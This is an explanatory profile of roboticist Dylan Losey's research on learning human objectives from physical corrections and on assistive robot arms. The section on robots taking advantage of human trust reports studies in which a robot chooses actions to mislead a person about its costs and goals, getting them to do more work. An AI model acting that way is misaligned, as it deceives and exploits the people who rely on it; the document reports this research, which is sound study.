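# Dylan Losey: career and research from Rice and Stanford to Virginia Tech

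## Losey's career and the problem he works on

Dylan Losey is an associate professor of mechanical engineering at Virginia Tech, where he leads the Collaborative Robotics Lab. He studies robots that share a task with a person, such as a robotic arm that helps a disabled adult eat. He wants to know how such a robot can work out what the person wants, and how the person can tell what the robot has learned. His methods draw on machine learning and control theory, the mathematics of using feedback to control machines.

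### Education, posts and honours

Losey earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from Vanderbilt University in 2014. He then moved to Rice University, where he earned a master's degree in 2016 and a doctorate in 2018 in Marcia O'Malley's Mechatronics and Haptic Interfaces Laboratory ("haptic" means related to touch). In 2017, during his doctorate, he was a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked on teaching a robot by pushing it. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford in 2019 and 2020, working on assistive robot arms and models of the people who use them, and joined Virginia Tech in 2020. These dates come from his Virginia Tech profile, *Dylan Losey*. In April 2026 the university's Board of Visitors made him a John R. Jones III Faculty Fellow, a title for mid-career staff with exceptional merit in research, teaching or service, according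 to Virginia Tech's *Dylan Losey named John R. Jones III Faculty Fellow*.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported his doctorate with a Graduate Research Fellowship from 2014 to 2018, and Rice gave him its Outstanding Ph.D. Thesis Award in 2019. He also won the best paper award from IEEE/ASME Transactions on Mechatronics, in 2017 according to his profile. The lab's publication list, Virginia Tech's *Publications*, includes only one article of his in that journal, from 2016, so the award was presumably for that article. He later won best paper awards from the Conference on Robot Learning and IEEE Transactions on Haptics.

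In 2024 he received a CAREER award, the NSF's grant for faculty early in their careers. Virginia Tech's *February 2024 Grants and Awards* (2024) lists the anticipated total as $687,424. Losey describes the project in a conference abstract with the same title as the grant, *Closing the Loop Between Learning and Communication for Assistive Robot Arms*. He wants to develop robots that learn to assist their users and feedback that shows users what the robot has learned, then combine the two in a single mathematical system in which person and robot adapt to each other. The grant also pays for teaching in which deaf and blind high school students will build interfaces that communicate with robot arms.

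### Giving a patient only the help needed

Losey's first research at Rice was about rehabilitation. People who have lost some use of an arm after a neurological injury can practise movements with a robot that guides the limb. This therapy works best when the patient takes an active part, so a robot that carries the arm through the whole exercise helps too much.

Pehlivan, Losey and O'Malley (2016) tried to solve this with what they called a minimal assist-as-needed controller. The controller estimates how much the patient is contributing, without using a force sensor. It uses a mathematical model of the robot to calculate how the machine should move under the torque (turning force) of its own motors. If the machine moves differently, the difference must come from the patient. The method assumes nothing in advance about what the patient can do, which matters because impairments vary so much.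 The controller then uses the estimate to compute an assisting torque that keeps the limb within an adjustable distance of the intended movement. A wider margin gives the patient more room to stray and recover unaided before the robot steps in.

Researchers had mostly validated controllers of this kind on healthy subjects. They later tried the minimal version with one impaired person, using muscle activation to measure involvement. A test with one patient can show that the controller works as designed, but not that it improves therapy. People with neurological injuries also often produce unintended forces through exaggerated reflexes or raised muscle tone, and an estimate of total force offers no obvious way to separate these from effort.

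### Motors that drive a joint through a spring

The probable prize-winner concerned hardware for touching people safely. In most robot arms the motor and gears connect rigidly to the part that moves. A series elastic actuator has a spring in between. The spring softens a collision, and it doubles as a force gauge, because the torque on the load follows directly from how far the spring has twisted:

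torque = spring stiffness × (motor angle − load angle)

To press with a chosen force, then, the motor only has to turn until the spring has twisted by the right amount. But the spring delays the motor's effort and tends to oscillate. A decade later, Mehta and Losey (2026) returned to this trade-off between safety and precision in *Combining Performance and Passivity in Linear Control of Series Elastic Actuators*.

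Engineers already had good force controllers for these actuators, but the better ones needed accurate measurements of the motor and spring. *A Time-Domain Approach to Control of Series Elastic Actuators* (Losey, Erwin and colleagues, 2016) presents a controller designed to work without them. The engineer specifies how an ideal actuator would respond to a command. While the real motor runs, the controller computes this ideal response, compares it with the actual one, and keeps adjusting its estimates of inertia, damping, stiffness and friction to shrink the gap, called the tracking error. The team defined a quantity that adds up the tracking error and the errors in the estimates, and proved that it never grows under their adjustment rule. It follows that the tracking error goes to zero even if the estimates stay inaccurate, as long as the equations describe the motor correctly.

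The adaptive controller worked fairly well in bench tests. The team fixed the output of a one-axis device in place, deliberately gave the controller wrong starting values, and asked for a force that swung between plus and minus 15 newtons every two seconds. Over 30 seconds the motor came to follow the ideal response more closely, even though the estimate of its mass settled at about twice the real value. The team thought the remaining error might come from play in the motor. They then compared their controller with a disturbance observer, a well-known alternative, while giving both an increasingly wrong value for the spring's stiffness. When that value reached two and a half times the true stiffness, the disturbance observer quickly became unstable, while the adaptive controller still reached its usual accuracy. Losey and colleagues did not claim that their method was better overall, because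 disturbance observers generally have stronger stability guarantees when the model of the motor is wrong.

The same paper dealt with a second safety problem, which arises under impedance control, a method that makes a robot yield to a push like a spring and then return to its planned path. If the engineer makes this imitated spring stiffer than the real spring inside the actuator, the robot may give out more energy than the person has put in, and contact can become unstable. Engineers call a machine "passive" if it never gives out more energy than was put in, and a passive machine in contact with a passive person is stable. Earlier studies had found that the standard controller guaranteed passivity only when the imitated spring was no stiffer than the real one.

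Losey and colleagues replaced that fixed limit with a running total of the net energy the robot has absorbed. At every instant, the controller multiplies force by velocity at the point of contact and adds the result to the total. While the total is above an upper threshold, the robot imitates the stiff spring the engineer asked for. Below a lower threshold, it switches to a softer setting that is known to be safe, and between the thresholds it blends the two. The robot can therefore feel stiffer than its own spring for a while, using energy it has already absorbed.

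To test this, a second motor pushed the actuator back and forth by a few millimetres while the actuator was set to imitate a spring twice as stiff as its own. It stayed passive in all nine two-minute trials. But with the baseline settings it felt one and a half times as stiff as its own spring only 30% of the time, and with the other settings between 16% and 52% of the time. The 52% came from lowering the upper threshold, which also reduced the safety margin by cutting the energy left in the account at the end from 0.0128 joules to 0.0008. No person took part in the test, and a motor that repeats one smooth motion is probably easier for the actuator to handle than a human hand.

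### Why a robot resumes its mistake

These early projects made contact safe and useful while it lasted. Most of Losey's later work starts instead from the observation that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, half a metre up. Someone nearby would like the cup lower, in case it spills, and pushes the arm down. Under impedance control the robot's motors respond with a force that Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write in essence as:

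force = stiffness × (planned position − actual position) + damping × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

The stiffness term pulls the arm back towards its plan, and the damping term resists sudden departures from the planned speed. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a steady push of 10 newtons lowers the cup by 10 centimetres. When the person lets go, the motors bring the cup back up to half a metre. The formula uses the planned position but doesn't change it, so the person has to hold the arm down all the way across the table and do the same again for the next cup. Electronics360's *Give a Robot a Nudge to Teach It a Task* (2017) pointed out that no trace of the nudge remains the next time the robot performs the operation.

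This is the right behaviour if the push was an accident, since someone who brushes past the arm does not want it to abandon its path. But impedance control responds the same way to a deliberate correction, where a person physically intervenes to change what the robot is doing.

Losey and O'Malley argue that if the robot simply follows the person's hand, the person has to lead throughout and the robot can no longer contribute much to the task. Other researchers had built systems in which the person and robot take turns leading, depending, for example, on how hard the person is pushing. Those systems adjust how firmly the robot holds to its trajectory, the planned sequence of positions it moves through, but the person's forces do not change the trajectory itself.

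### Working back from a push to what the person wants

A correction lasts only if it changes what the robot uses to choose its trajectory. In much of Losey's work, this is an objective (many papers call it a reward function), which gives every possible trajectory a score that the robot tries to maximise. The score is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the task such as the length of the path or the cup's closeness to the table. The robot can take only these features into account, and the weights set how much each one counts.

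A small invented example shows how this works. Say the robot can choose between a direct path, 1 metre long and on average 0.5 metres above the table, and a low path, 1.2 metres long and 0.1 metres above it. The objective subtracts the length and also subtracts the height multiplied by a weight *w*:

score = −length − *w* × height

If *w* is 0, the direct path scores −1.0 and the low one −1.2, so the robot carries the cup high. If *w* is 1, the scores are −1.5 and −1.3, so it takes the low path. The two scores are equal at *w* = 0.5.

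A robot normally starts with weights and computes the best trajectory. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a person's objective from their behaviour. If someone pushes the cup from the direct path down to the low one, and we assume they prefer the result, then their *w* must be above 0.5. The robot can raise its own *w* to match and plan again. Because this changes the scoring rather than one particular path, the robot will keep the cup low after the person lets go and on later trips, even from a different starting point.

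The inference is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The push shows that *w* is more than 0.5, but 0.6 and 6 fit equally well and could lead to quite different behaviour with more than two paths to choose from. People can also be clumsy, so someone who means only to lower the cup may push it sideways as well. A robot that treats every part of that push as intended will learn a preference the person does not have. Many versions of inverse reinforcement learning therefore treat behaviour as noisy evidence, assuming that a person is likely, but not certain, to choose a trajectory that scores well by their own objective.

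The list of features is another assumption, and maybe a more serious one. If nobody gave the robot a feature for height, no choice of weights can express what the person wanted, and the robot may infer that the push was about some other feature that happened to change at the same time. Mehta and Losey note in the abstract of a 2023 paper that some existing methods assume information about the features and the structure of the reward. Their method learns the reward from scratch.

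Even when the robot infers the right weight, the person cannot tell that it has. Someone who has just pushed the arm down will not know until the next cup whether they have to push again.

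## Rice and Berkeley: teaching a robot by pushing it

Before Losey tried to learn a person's objective, he and O'Malley developed a simpler way to give a push a lasting effect. Their method, trajectory deformation, changes the next part of the robot's planned path when a person pushes the arm. It runs alongside impedance control, so the arm still yields like a spring.

### Bending the path ahead

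At each moment of a push, the computer shifts the planned positions for the next second or so. In essence:

new path = old path + sensitivity × force × shape

The shape is a smooth hump, zero at both ends and highest in the middle. To derive it, Losey and O'Malley balanced moving the path in the direction of the person's force against keeping the change low in jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), because people's own reaching movements are smooth in this sense. They also required the bent stretch to join the old path at the same position and velocity, so that the person never feels a sudden jump in force. The calculation assumes that the present force continues, since nobody can know how hard the person will push in the next second.

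The sensitivity setting controls how much a person's push changes the robot's planned path. If it is high, a light touch moves the path a long way, and if it is close to zero, the path hardly changes. An accidental bump would also change the path, so in their experiment the researchers smoothed the force signal and ignored forces below a minimum.

Ten Rice students tried the method on the OpenWrist, an exoskeleton for wrist rehabilitation. They moved a cursor on a screen by bending their wrists. Without their input, the robot would move the cursor around a circle and through two obstacles, so the students had to steer around them. Each student did this with impedance control alone and with deformation added, after 50 practice laps with each.

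With deformation, the students applied about half as much torque (2.25 newton-metres on average, against 4.64) and pushed for 21% of each lap instead of 58%. Their movements were also smoother. But the cursor spent 1.4% of the time touching obstacles, up from 0.7%, and strayed further from the circle where there were no obstacles. Neither difference was statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

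The students also had to steer around the same two obstacles on every lap. Each deformation lasted 1.25 seconds, and then the robot returned to its original circle. Losey and O'Malley suggested that a robot could instead learn what the person was trying to achieve and replan the whole path. They expected this to require less pushing, but thought deformation might be more intuitive.

### From a bent path to a preference

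Losey worked on that idea in Anca Dragan's lab at Berkeley between May and August 2017, according to the notes to Nash's *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2018), a podcast interview with him and Andrea Bajcsy, then a doctoral student there. The two contributed equally to the paper of the same name, by Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017). They argued that if the robot's path was the best one for its objective and someone still felt the need to push, the objective was probably wrong. In Rice University's *Engineers refine method to instruct robots to collaborate through demonstration* (2017), Losey argued that a push usually comes from someone with "a reason to interact", so a robot should learn from it rather than dismiss it as random.

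The method assumes that the person has an objective with particular weights, which the robot cannot observe. It also assumes that people tend to push towards better outcomes:

probability of a push ∝ e^(best total score the robot can reach after that push)

The score here is the person's own, so helpful pushes are likely and harmful ones are possible but rare. In principle, the robot could work backwards from a push by calculating how likely it would have been under every possible set of weights. Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, a series of decisions where part of the situation is hidden. Solving it exactly takes far too long to do while someone is holding the arm.

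Bajcsy and colleagues therefore simplified it. Their robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights and plans as if that estimate were correct, so it never makes a movement just to find out more. It also compares whole paths instead of individual pushes, and this is where trajectory deformation comes back in. The robot bends its planned path according to the push and treats the result as the path the person intended. It doesn't simply follow this intended path, but adds up the features along both paths and adjusts its weights:

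new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

The number α is the learning rate, which sets how far one push can move the weights. The rule comes from looking for weights that make the intended path score as far above the planned one as possible, with a penalty for moving a long way from the old weights. For one push and one weight, if Δ is the difference in the feature, the robot maximises

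new weight × Δ − (new weight − old weight)² / 2α

The slope of this expression is zero when the weight has changed by α × Δ, which is the update rule. Other researchers had already used much the same rule to improve a robot's next attempt at a task. Bajcsy and colleagues derived it from their model of the person and applied it during the current attempt.

Because the push changes the weights, it can affect parts of the path that the person never touched. If someone pushes the arm away from one obstacle, the new plan also stays further from the next one. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the Berkeley work, compared learning with deformation in a simulation where the user wanted a cup kept away from a laptop. The learning robot followed the preferred path by itself after four corrections, while deformation took more corrections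 and more effort.

They also tested how much the simplifications worsened performance, using a problem with only two possible objectives, where they could track the probability of each. The fuller method had a regret (the score lost compared with perfect behaviour) of 0.55 on a normalised scale, against 0.62 for the fast one. The difference is small, but a problem this simple can't show how it would grow with many features.

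After each update, the robot replans the path from the original start, even though the arm is already partway along. If it replanned from wherever the person had just moved the arm, the arm would never resist, and the person could not feel whether the plan still differed from what they wanted.

### When a push changes too much

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the robot has one weight for closeness to the table and one for closeness to the person, both starting at 0, and α is 0.5. Someone pushes the cup down but also pulls it slightly towards themselves. The intended path therefore scores 0.6 higher on closeness to the table and 0.2 higher on closeness to the person. If the robot updates both weights, it gets

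(0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.2) = (0.3, 0.1)

The robot will now carry the cup lower, but it will also favour paths nearer the person, which the person never wanted. To get the second weight back to 0, the person has to push the cup away again.

In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), the same four researchers proposed updating only the feature that changed most. In the example, this gives (0.3, 0), and the accidental pull has no effect. The person can still correct a different feature a moment later.

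The 2021 paper includes a simulated user who tended to pull the arm towards their body while trying to lower the cup. This user had to intervene at an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated all features at once, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The two rules performed identically with a user who made perfect corrections.

The new rule relies on the intended change being the largest. If the push in the example had changed the features by (0.2, 0.6), the robot would have ended up with (0, 0.3) and learned only the mistake.

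### Two studies with people

The team tested both ideas at Berkeley with the JACO2, a seven-joint arm. In the first study, ten people corrected a robot that was carrying a cup at an angle, too high above the table, or over a laptop. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control. Only one weight was wrong in each task, so the choice between the two update rules made no difference.

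When the robot learned, participants pushed with significantly less force and for less time, and the robot's path came closer to the desired one. In a survey scored out of 7, the average rating for how well the robot understood what they wanted rose from 1.70 to 5.10, and the rating for how little effort it required rose from 1.25 to 5.10.

The understanding scores probably overstate the method's benefit. One statement participants rated was "The robot learned from my corrections", and the impedance robot was designed not to learn. The savings in force and time are better evidence, but they also come from comparison with a robot that always returned to its old plan. Nobody in the study used deformation without learning, which had already halved the students' effort on the OpenWrist.

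Participants found the robot about as predictable with learning as without, rating how easily they could anticipate its response at 4.70 and 4.90 respectively. One said that after a hard enough push the robot would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. A second attempt at a task brought a marginal improvement with impedance control and none with learning. These results fit Losey and O'Malley's earlier suspicion that replanning would be less intuitive than bending the path.

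The second study used twelve participants to compare the two update rules. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using, but not how to teach it.

Updating one feature at a time clearly helped when both features were wrong, bringing the final weights closer to the correct ones. The results were mixed when only the height was wrong. Compared with the robot that updated everything, this one better preserved the cup's angle, which had been right from the start, but learned the height less accurately. This is possibly because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the whole update went to the wrong feature.

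In both tasks the one-at-a-time rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. But the rule didn't significantly change how long or how hard they pushed.

These studies were small, and 21 of the 22 participants had technical backgrounds. The experimenters chose the objective and showed each participant the path to teach. This made it possible to score the robot, but it meant the studies tested whether people could pass on a goal they had been given. People with vague preferences of their own might push less consistently.

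The robot also worked with only two or three features, all known in advance and easy for a person to understand. It could not learn preferences about timing, such as wanting the arm to slow down near the end. The studies measured learning only within a single task. Robohub's article about the project, *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), lists open questions including how and when to carry a learned objective over to new tasks.

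### Tracking how uncertain the weights are

The update rule gives the robot a set of weights but no measure of how well the evidence supports them. Suppose a laptop sits near a table, and someone pushes the arm away from the laptop. The arm also moves away from the table, so the robot learns to avoid both, although the person may not mind it crossing the table. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018), Losey and O'Malley wanted the robot to end up confident that it should avoid the laptop but unsure about the table.

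They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The update looks almost the same as before, but a calculated quantity called the Kalman gain replaces the fixed learning rate:

new weights = old weights + gain × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

The gain is larger when the current weights are uncertain and smaller when people's corrections are noisy. For example, suppose a single weight has an uncertainty (variance) of 1, the correction noise is 1, and the feature rises one for one with the weight. The gain for the first correction is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and the uncertainty falls to 0.5. The gain for the second is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.33, so each correction counts for less as evidence builds up.

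The gain also depends on how much changing the weight would change the feature. If the laptop is so far away that no sensible correction would alter the arm's distance from it by much, the gain for that weight is close to zero and the uncertainty about the weight stays the same.

Losey and O'Malley proposed two uses for this information. During teaching, the robot can pick situations in which a correction will reveal the most, such as by starting closer to the table. It can work this out beforehand because the expected drop in uncertainty doesn't depend on what the person does. After teaching, it can plan cautiously by considering weights one standard deviation either side of its estimate and preparing for the worst of them. In the example, it would stay off the table.

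They tested the filter only on simulated users, in 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the robot's starting position. The users moved only one point on the path at a time, which broke the filter's assumptions about noise. Even so, the filter learned faster than the fixed-rate rule. Choosing the arrangement helped most when the robot already knew one preference well and the other poorly. A robot in someone's home could probably choose its own starting position but not where the laptop goes.

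Tracking uncertainty does not help if the right objective isn't among the ones the robot can represent. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, also from Dragan's group, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) pointed out that existing methods identify the hypothesis most likely to be correct without checking whether any of them is.

### The connection to AI alignment

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research centre working on AI that acts in line with what people want, publicised both Berkeley conference papers in the notices *Anca Dragan Publishes "Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction"* (2017) and *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). Dragan was one of CHAI's principal investigators. The Open Philanthropy Project, which has also funded AI safety research, helped pay for the 2017 work, along with the NSF and the US Air Force's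 research office.

In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Losey and colleagues call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning "the most general formulation" of physical human-robot interaction. Dragan and three colleagues had introduced this idea in 2016 as a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's objective, but only the person knows what it is. Solving the game gives the best behaviour for both players. The person might do something slightly inefficient because it teaches the robot more, and the robot can interpret the action with that in mind.

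Losey's method solves a much narrower problem. It assumes the person corrects mistakes in a fixed way, and the Berkeley robot never acts in order to learn. Like the alignment work, it starts with a machine that has to act on an objective it cannot observe.

### Learning from when people push

The Berkeley robot learns only from pushes. When nobody touches the arm, the intended path is the same as the planned one, so the update is zero. If someone watches contentedly for ten seconds and then grabs the arm, the robot learns only from the grab.

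Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also tried to learn from what the robot did before the correction. They kept the Berkeley papers' assumption that a person prefers the corrected behaviour to what it replaced, and added the assumption that the person thought the robot was getting steadily worse until they stepped in. They used both assumptions to form pairs of behaviours, one better than the other, and trained small neural networks on these pairs to score behaviour, instead of using a weighted sum of features.

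Their data consisted of 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Comparing the corrected movement with the planned one, moment by moment, worked well for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. The lead-up to the correction was better for predicting when the person would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds in tuning runs, against 1.18 seconds for the moment-by-moment comparison. An alternative assumption, that the robot's behaviour first improves and then gets worse, did less well on both tests. Combining the lead-up and the correction worked well on both, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data.

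For the moment-by-moment comparison, switching from a weighted sum to a neural network cut the error in inferring the goal from 1.57 to 0.07 on the researchers' measure. This improvement may not carry over directly to the Berkeley tasks, because the features here described the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal, and not things like the height of a cup. Wang and Fitzgerald also haven't yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so it is unclear whether their approach would reduce the amount of pushing, which the Berkeley studies measured.

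## Stanford: controlling assistive robots and modelling their users

The Berkeley method requires the user to push a robot arm by hand. Many disabled people who could use such an arm at mealtimes cannot do that, and instead control it with a joystick or by sipping and puffing on a tube. As a postdoc in Dorsa Sadigh's group at Stanford, Losey tried to make these controls easier to use. He also studied how a robot should plan when people draw conclusions from its behaviour and change their own in response.

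### Two joystick axes for seven joints

A joystick has two axes, while the arms in Losey's user studies had seven joints. Assistive arms usually handle this mismatch with modes. In one mode the joystick moves the robot's hand horizontally, in another it raises and turns the hand, and in a third it tilts the hand. Someone who wants to cut a piece of tofu and then stab it with a fork has to change modes at least four times.

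In *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) replaced the modes with latent actions, learned low-dimensional inputs that a computer translates into movements of the whole arm. Most of an arm's possible movements are useless for any given task. Pouring a glass of water, for example, mainly involves carrying the glass level and tipping it, so one joystick axis could control each motion.

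To find suitable axes, the researchers guided the arm by hand through related tasks and recorded its state (the joint positions) and its action (how the joints were moving) at each moment. They then trained a neural network called a conditional autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder compresses each state and action into two numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the action from those two numbers and the state. The version they gave to users minimises

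loss = |recorded action − rebuilt action|² + λ × irregularity

The irregularity term measures how far the distribution of the compressed numbers is from a standard bell curve, and λ sets the term's weight. Once the network is trained, the joystick supplies the two numbers and the decoder turns them into movement. Because the decoder also receives the arm's state, pressing right might move the fork towards the tofu when it is far away, but tilt the fork when it is above the tofu.

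The team wanted the mapping to have three properties:

- **Controllability:** some sequence of joystick inputs can take the arm between any two states in the demonstrations.
- **Consistency:** the same input has a similar effect in similar states, so the arm doesn't suddenly reverse while the user holds the joystick still.
- **Scalability:** a larger input produces a larger movement.

Training encourages these properties but doesn't guarantee them. In simulations where an arm had to trace a wave using a single input, networks whose decoder received the arm's state had 1% to 4% of the error of principal component analysis, a standard linear way to compress data. Networks without this information did about as badly as the linear method.

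In the first user study, ten people from Stanford tried to position a fork above one of three marshmallows, and succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts. The researchers compared them with 24 people in an existing dataset who had done the same task using modes and various amounts of automatic assistance. The Stanford group succeeded more often, and took less time than people with the most effective level of assistance. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed.

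The second study was a fairer test, because the same eleven people used both latent actions and ordinary control to make a simplified apple pie by pouring in eggs and flour, adding an apple and stirring. The network had learned the latent actions from less than seven minutes of demonstrations. With them, participants finished significantly faster, used the joystick less and rated the task as easier. They did not clearly prefer latent actions, though, and said they enjoyed the greater freedom of ordinary control. One participant accidentally turned the arm upside down and could not turn it back, because the demonstrations included nothing like that position.

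### Help with precise movements

With latent actions alone, a slip of the joystick can move the fork away from the food. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, therefore added shared autonomy, which combines the person's inputs with the robot's own assistance:

movement = (1 − α) × user's movement + α × assistance

The number α sets how much control the robot has. The robot starts with a list of possible goals, such as the plates on a table, and uses the joystick inputs to estimate how likely each one is. The assistance pulls towards every goal, with each pull weighted by that goal's probability. Suppose there are plates at 0 and 60 centimetres and the fork is at 20. If both plates are equally likely, the total pull is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 40 = 10, towards the midpoint. If the first plate has a probability of 90%, the total pull is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1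 × 40 = −14, which is most of the way to that plate.

The decoder also receives these probabilities. While no goal is clearly the most likely, the joystick mainly chooses between plates. Once one goal is, the same inputs control how the fork cuts, stabs or scoops.

This creates a problem for people who change their minds. In simulation, users who first headed for the wrong coffee cup could get stuck there because joystick inputs no longer led to the other cup. Jeon and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the network during training for keeping movements towards every goal available.

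Ten students then used the arm to serve tofu and to dip a marshmallow in icing and rice. Assistance kept the fork closer to the plates, with or without latent actions. Latent actions helped participants change the fork's angle between stabbing and scooping, whereas with assistance and ordinary control they kept it at the stabbing angle. They finished fastest when they had both latent actions and assistance.

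In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021) tried the combined system with two disabled men who had used assistive arms for two and three years. Because of the pandemic, the men controlled the Stanford robot from home with an on-screen joystick and live video. Stabbing a marshmallow and dipping it in icing and sprinkles took each of them more than five minutes with ordinary control and less than two with the combined system.

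This is encouraging, especially as both men had years of practice with ordinary control. But video delay and poor depth perception may have affected the results. The men also had no assistance when using ordinary control, so the comparison cannot show how much latent actions contributed.

One of the men said the joystick directions were "a little bit confusing" for the first minute or two. The same paper offers a remedy. Users watch a few robot movements and indicate the joystick direction they would expect to produce each one. The robot generalises from these answers by assuming that people expect controls to be proportional, reversible and consistent. In simulation, ten answers with these assumptions worked almost as well as a thousand without them.

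The Stanford system could not help with a task missing from its demonstrations. Losey and colleagues suggested that users could switch to ordinary control, complete the task and add a recording of it to the training data. Losey's own lab later worked on removing the need for demonstrations in the 2022 paper *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations*.

### When a person trusts the robot's behaviour

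In the Berkeley work, the person knew the objective and the robot had to infer it. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) reversed these roles. The robot knows its own objective and the person's, which may differ, and the person has to infer the robot's from its actions.

They treated this as a two-player game where each player maximises their own total reward. A "trusting" person assumes the robot acts as it would if everyone already knew its objective, and so never suspects that an action is meant to influence them. A robot programmed to account for this can choose actions for the impression they give the person.

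Their main example involves setting a table over two rounds. The person and the robot can each carry up to two plates per round, though not at the same time. Both want plates on the table but would rather the other carried them:

reward = plates on the table at the end − cost × (plates carried)², with the cost added up over both rounds

The robot's cost is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. If both costs are common knowledge, Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does the work. It carries two plates each round and gets 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, while the person gets 4.

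Now suppose the person doesn't know the robot's cost, and the robot brings only one plate in the first round. A robot that isn't trying to influence anyone would choose one plate over two only if 1 − cost is greater than 2 − 4 × cost, which means its cost is above 1/3. The trusting person therefore concludes that carrying is hard for the robot, and brings two plates in the second round. The robot gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person gets 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot has gained 0.4 at the person's expense, and the table has one fewer plate.

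Nobody programmed this robot to deceive. The misleading action is simply the one that earns it the most reward.

A fully rational person would allow for the possibility of manipulation, but this doesn't always protect them. If they initially think that any cost from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely, a single plate still persuades them to help. If they are instead fairly sure at the start that the cost is low, a single plate doesn't persuade them, and the robot carries all four plates. A trusting person who starts with this second belief still gets misled.

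The example shows that a robot can benefit from a person's trust, but not that this is common or always harmful. In a simulation where a person and a robot pushed a table, the robot first pulled it the wrong way so that the person would take over, and both did better than under the two alternative strategies tested. This may be partly because the robot's effort really was penalised much more heavily than the simulated person first thought. When the person did not learn from the robot's actions, the strategy could backfire.

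The user study was much simpler than the model. Ten volunteers used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart while a virtual robot also applied forces. In one condition the robot always pushed to keep the pole upright, and in the other it unbalanced the pole at the start, following a simple rule inspired by the model.

Participants were active for significantly more of the time with the unbalancing robot, but the pole was upright for less of it. Their agreement that the robot wanted the pole upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, although they felt they understood the two robots about equally well. Losey and Sadigh concluded that the robot had misled participants, since keeping the pole upright was one of its goals. Its other goal was to get people more involved, so participants who thought its objective differed from theirs were partly right.

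The extra activity is also weak evidence for the model, because a pole that someone keeps tipping over needs more correction whatever the person believes about the robot's objective. Losey and Sadigh thought the approach could help prevent too much assistance in rehabilitation, the problem Losey had worked on at Rice. Losey's lab later studied influence over longer periods and whether robots should be transparent.

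### Predicting and steering a partner

Solving such games soon becomes too slow as robots and tasks get more complicated. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) instead used reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error. This is difficult because a partner or opponent also adapts, so a response that worked in one round may fail in the next.

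Their robot uses a neural network to summarise the other player's overall strategy in a few numbers, learned from earlier rounds, rather than predicting every movement. According to the Stanford AI Lab, the robot learns to predict this strategy and respond to it. It also learns how its behaviour in one round affects the other player's strategy in the next, and it can use this to steer the other player.

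A hypothetical air hockey game shows how steering an opponent differs from predicting one. Suppose a robot saves 90% of shots on its left and 60% on its right, and its opponent always aims at the side opposite where the robot finished the last round. If the robot predicts every shot perfectly but stays on the side it just defended, the shots will alternate between left and right, and it will save 75% on average. If it moves back to the right after every round, all the shots will come to its left, and it will save 90%.

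Xie and colleagues tested the method in several simulations and on a real air hockey robot. It learned to influence artificial opponents. The full version was too brittle to use with people, so the one human expert in the tests played against a version that predicted strategies without trying to influence them. The paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning, which received 475 submissions, according to the technology news site Synced (2020).

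Sadigh's group later worked, without Losey, on making the other player more predictable. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues rewarded a robot for steering its partner towards a single strategy, and found that this made learning the task more efficient in simulation.

### Interpreting several pushes together

Losey also returned to physical corrections with the Stanford group, in a paper published after he moved to Virginia Tech. The Berkeley update rule treats each push as separate evidence about what the person wants. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can go wrong when one push only makes sense together with the next.

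A person might see two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. They can hold only one arm at a time, so they push the first towards the right place, which squeezes the bag, and then move the second to restore the bag's shape. Taken alone, the first push suggests that the person doesn't mind squashing the groceries.

Li and colleagues' robot scores the whole sequence. For each objective the person might have, it adds up how good the robot's path would be after every push, giving earlier pushes less weight, and subtracts a penalty for the person's effort. It then compares the total with the best that anyone could have achieved under that objective with the same number of pushes:

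likelihood of the pushes ≈ e^(actual total − best possible total)

This comparison allows for the squeezing that was unavoidable. Finding the best sequence is slow because the computer has to choose both when to push and how hard. The researchers therefore calculated these sequences in advance for a set of candidate objectives, which let the robot update its estimate during the task.

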